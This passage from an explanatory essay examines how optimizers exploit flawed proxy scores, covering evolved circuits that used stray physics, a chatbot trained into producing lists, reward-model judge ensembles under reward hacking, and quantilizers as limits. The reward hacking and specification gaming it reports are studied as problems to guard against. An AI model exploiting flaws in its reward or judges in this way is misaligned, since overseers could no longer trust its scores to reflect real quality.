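The thickness of the door panel isn't part of the outer shape, so none of the model's inputs would distinguish a thin panel from a thick one, even though a thin one might buckle at high speed.

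A short argument shows what a penalty can do in each case. Let φ(x) be the list of features that the model receives for design x. The proxy score and the estimated uncertainty are both calculated from that list, so the optimizer maximizes

r(φ(x)) − λu(φ(x)).

If two designs have the same features, this expression gives them the same value for every λ. An ensemble doesn't help if its members all receive the same features. A conservative objective model lowers its prediction for both designs or for neither, and a trust region measured in the same features puts them at the same point. The search neither favors nor avoids the thin panel, so it will end up with one if a change that reduces drag also makes the panel thinner.

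The steep roof changes the features, so the penalty can rise. The crease changes them too, but the penalty depends on how unusual the crease is, not on how hard it is to stamp. If few cars in the data have creases, the penalty will happen to steer the search away from them. If the company then measures the drag of a thousand creased cars, the uncertainty will fall and the penalty will no longer steer the search away from creases, even though they are still just as hard to stamp.

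Chatbot training can produce the same kind of gap. In Gupta and colleagues' 2025 experiments, an ordinary training method turned nearly all of a chatbot's dialogue answers into lists. The reward model could detect a list, but people had compared single answers, so no comparison measured the effect of getting a list every time.

An everyday question can also leave out a variable that affects the answer. Liu and colleagues describe how a reward model reduces a prompt and response to a list of features (4,096 numbers for the language model LLaMA 7B) and calculates the score from that list. In one of their examples, the prompt asks who the South African president is, and the rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma", which was correct until 2018. Because the prompt doesn't include the date, the features, the score and any penalty based on them are the same whether someone asks in 2017 or 2019.

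### Circuits that used their surroundings

Two experiments with evolved electronics show how readily a search uses variables that designers leave out. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip of reprogrammable logic cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It could use 100 cells and no clock. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

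A string of 1,800 bits determined each configuration. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone. He based the score on the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. The algorithm then bred the next 50 strings, favouring high scorers. The last visible faults disappeared after about 4,100 generations, and the full run of 5,000 took two to three weeks.

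To find which cells mattered, Thompson then held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that didn't affect performance, until only 32 working cells remained. Some of these had no connected path to the output. According to the circuit diagram they could have no effect, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. He suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

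These cells are an example of a missing variable. Suppose a designer had trained a model on diagrams that showed only the connected parts. Two configurations that differed only in an unconnected cell would have the same features, so the model would give them the same score and the same uncertainty, even though one would work well on the chip and the other badly.

Thompson's circuit did its job. He measured every candidate on the real chip, so the search improved actual performance, though by means no designer had intended. In the second experiment, the score was misleading.

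*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target was 25 kHz, and 10 of the 20 runs came within 1 percent of it. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. The score was based on samples taken over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable for that long. The score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise, because evolution was very unlikely to get started otherwise.

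Other circuits depended on the laboratory equipment. In earlier experiments, some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, because it gave them a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory's mains supply was extensively filtered.

A simulation would probably not have produced the radio. Bird and Layzell point out that whoever writes a simulation must decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit, and people include only what they think is relevant. Leaving out the computers would have prevented the false success, but it is also easy to leave out something that a real success depends on. The evolved oscillators didn't oscillate in simulation, even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the physical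 circuit.

A missing variable can cause trouble even when the designer knows about it. The recordings from Li, Krause and Hutter's walking robot didn't show whether a foot was touching the ground, which may partly explain why their policies got worse as the share of real data rose above 20 percent.

### What the judges' own scores cannot show

Models that lack the same variable can make the same error without disagreeing, as the reward models did with long summaries. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the models' scores alone are not enough to measure such an error.

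They consider J judges, which can be reward models or language models, scoring the responses to one prompt. Judge j gives response a the score

rⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a),

where q(a) is the response's true quality, bⱼ is a constant offset, and eⱼ(a) is an error that varies from one response to the next. The average of the judges' errors changes the ensemble's mean score, so a search can exploit it. The differences between each judge's error and that average cause disagreement, and they cancel in the mean.

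If each judge's error has variance σ², the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, and the judges have the same offset, then

variance of the mean's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement between judges always add up to σ². With five judges, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68 and the expected disagreement is 0.32. Five independent judges would reduce the variance to 0.2. The five correlated judges are as accurate as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent ones.

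The paper then shows that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the offsets are zero, the response with the highest mean score among K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the mean's error. For 1,000 candidates, this limit is about 3.1 with the correlated judges and 1.7 with independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.6 would still have a limit of 2.9.

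A designer needs to know ρ to use these formulas but can't work it out from the judges' scores alone. If any function h(a) that averages zero over the responses is added to the true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, the scores and the disagreement stay the same but the shared error changes. In the example, a disagreement of 0.32 is compatible with no shared error, which would make the limit about 1.1, or with a shared error of variance 10, which would make it 11.8. To tell which is closer to the truth, the designer needs outside information or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

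In all 120 settings that Afrin and Shihab simulated with normally distributed errors, the bounds held but were loose. The quality lost by choosing the wrong response never exceeded 12 percent of its bound.

A test with real models used five reward models and grade-school math problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an exact check showed which were right. The reported averages imply that 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score across the reward models gave a correct answer for 12 of those 44 problems. Using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement between the models gave 13 each, and the best single model gave 9. No rule clearly beat the mean, although chosen answers were less overrated when five models were combined than when one was used alone. With so few correct answers to find, the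 test could have missed modest differences.

In another test, four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the test used a separate reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. When that model scores a response too low, every judge appears to overrate the response by the same amount. If the reward model's errors have a variance of 0.5 in the five-judge example, the error of the judges' mean score appears to have a variance of 1.18 instead of 0.68, while the disagreement among the judges stays at 0.32.

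Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two separate measures of quality. The designer calculates the mean's error against each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Because the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other, the noise averages out and leaves 0.68. In a simulation, the method recovered the true value to within 0.002 at every noise level.

The correction requires each measure's errors to average zero and to be unrelated to the other measure's errors and to the judges' errors. If the shared error in the example is a preference for long answers, and both measures have it to the same degree, it cancels in both comparisons and the correction gives 0.08. An exact check combined with a learned judge is therefore more trustworthy than two similar language models. Judges from different model families may also be poor measures. On open-ended prompts,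 two such judges held out of the ensembles had a rank correlation of −0.21. Harm that neither measure records goes undetected, whatever their errors are.

The correction has worked only on synthetic data so far. In the math test, 80 pairs of answers typically gave an estimated variance of 0.017 with a safety margin of about 0.61, so a guarantee based on the correction was uninformative. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

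### Limiting how much likelier any action can become

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers proposed another kind of limit, one that doesn't use features. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes it in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. The designer starts with a base distribution γ, such as the actions people usually take, weighted by how often they take them. A quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 1 percent when q is 0.01.

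No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a),

where P is the quantilizer's distribution. Nobody has to know what the cost is or have a model that represents it. Best-of-N makes no action more than N times as likely, so its factor is N.

Suppose the changes engineers usually make to a machine cause $50 of unnoticed damage on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause at most $5,000 per change on average, and best-of-100 has the same limit. If the company can accept an average of $1,000, q has to be at least 0.05.

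The table shows how much proxy score a looser cap buys when the scores under γ follow a standard normal distribution.

| Largest increase in any expected cost | Average score, quantilizer | Average score, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 times | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 times | 3.37 | 3.24 |

For any cap on how many times more likely an action can become, the quantilizer has the highest possible average score. A designer can approximate it by drawing 1,000 actions and choosing at random among the 10 that score highest, which makes no action more than 100 times as likely. Under that cap, the probability of a one-in-a-million action could rise to at most one in 10,000, whereas a KL limit of about 1 nat could let it reach one in ten. The cap also applies to handing the task to another optimizer that has no safeguard.

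The cap also limits good actions. Thompson's first generation was in effect a best-of-50 selection from random configurations, and the winner output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. Random configurations almost never encode a working circuit, so a quantilizer based on them would have needed an enormous cap to be useful.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution, and a low average cost is not enough to make that distribution safe. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits can mask hidden costs in the average. Suppose 90 percent of the usual actions have a hidden effect of +5 and the other 10 percent have one of −55, for an average of −1. If the proxy ranks the bad actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets −55 every time, although multiplying the average by 10 would suggest a loss of at most 10. When hidden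 benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee unless it copies the base distribution.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward without falling but was scored on leaning forward. Ordinary optimization exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than it each time. They clearly beat imitation of human demonstrations only on the hopping robot, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The paper's summary claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so they followed the cap only approximately.

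The limit on damage also depends on the environment staying the same. Engineers' usual changes may cause little damage because someone is always watching the machine. If that person leaves, the same changes may cause far more damage, and the limit rises to the cap times that larger amount.

### Repeated decisions

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make a series of decisions. Suppose each of six decisions has its own quantilizer with q = 0.1, and harm occurs only if all six choices are of a kind people make 1 percent of the time. People choosing independently would cause the harm once in a trillion sequences. The quantilizers can make each such choice 10 percent of the time, so they can cause the harm once in a million sequences, a million times as often.

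Applying a single quantilizer to whole plans restores the factor of 10 but gives up most of the benefit. If a plan consists of 100 independent decisions with standard normal scores, drawing from the best 10 percent of plans raises the expected score per decision by about 0.18, compared with 1.75 for separate quantilizers.

An intermediate option is to assume that harm adds up from step to step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* represents this harm as an unknown penalty in the reward for each step. It shows that the best policy under this assumption can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

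Limiting a policy's occupancy, the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, is enough to bound the average of penalties of this kind. If no share is more than C times what it is under a trusted policy, the average penalty is at most C times what it is under that policy. For example, if the trusted policy is human behaviour, people spend 0.2 percent of their time on a risky manoeuvre, and C is 10, the new policy can spend at most 2 percent of its time on that manoeuvre.

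This limit depends on the state description, so it can fail when a variable is missing. Suppose operators run a pump for one minute in every twenty, and the recorded state includes the flow rate but not the pump's temperature. A new policy runs the pump for three hours straight in every sixty and burns it out. Both policies run the pump 5 percent of the time, so their occupancies can be the same. A cap on whole plans would still help, because the operators almost never run the pump for three hours straight.

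### Measuring, sensing and removing the freedom

Measurements of the real system can include effects that no model represents, so the ratio test can detect an error that every model shares. But a measurement includes only what affects the measured quantity during the test. The radio circuits passed a 2-millisecond test, and the oscillators that depended on the soldering iron would have passed any test in that laboratory while the iron was plugged in.

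Tests should therefore vary the conditions, for example by using another room, another copy of the hardware, or different measuring equipment. When researchers replaced the transistors in a typical evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Varied tests can still miss rare failures, because a few successes rule out only high failure rates. Damage that takes years to appear requires a longer test or a separate estimate.

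Adding sensors can supply a variable that a model was missing. With a temperature sensor on the pump, a model could distinguish a cool pump from one about to fail. The model would still need data that link high temperatures to failures, and each added input increases the amount of data it needs. Someone also has to suspect that temperature matters. Recording a broad outcome, such as the total repair bill, takes less foresight because many causes affect it, but the bill may arrive too late to prevent the damage. A sensor can also become part of the system it measures, as the oscilloscope did.

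Physical constraints can prevent harm without any model of it. Thompson could safely load random strings onto his chip because its internal connections run in only one direction, so no configuration could join two outputs and damage it. A thermal switch would similarly protect the pump by cutting the power whenever the motor gets too hot, whatever the controller does.

Physical limits block only the routes that someone has thought of, and sometimes they don't block even those completely. For example, the laboratory's mains filtering didn't isolate the oscillators from the soldering iron. Limits also rule out some good designs. Bird and Layzell say that constraining evolution makes circuits easier to understand but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional ones. Ordinary design rules would have forbidden both the feedback loops and the timing mechanism in Thompson's circuit.
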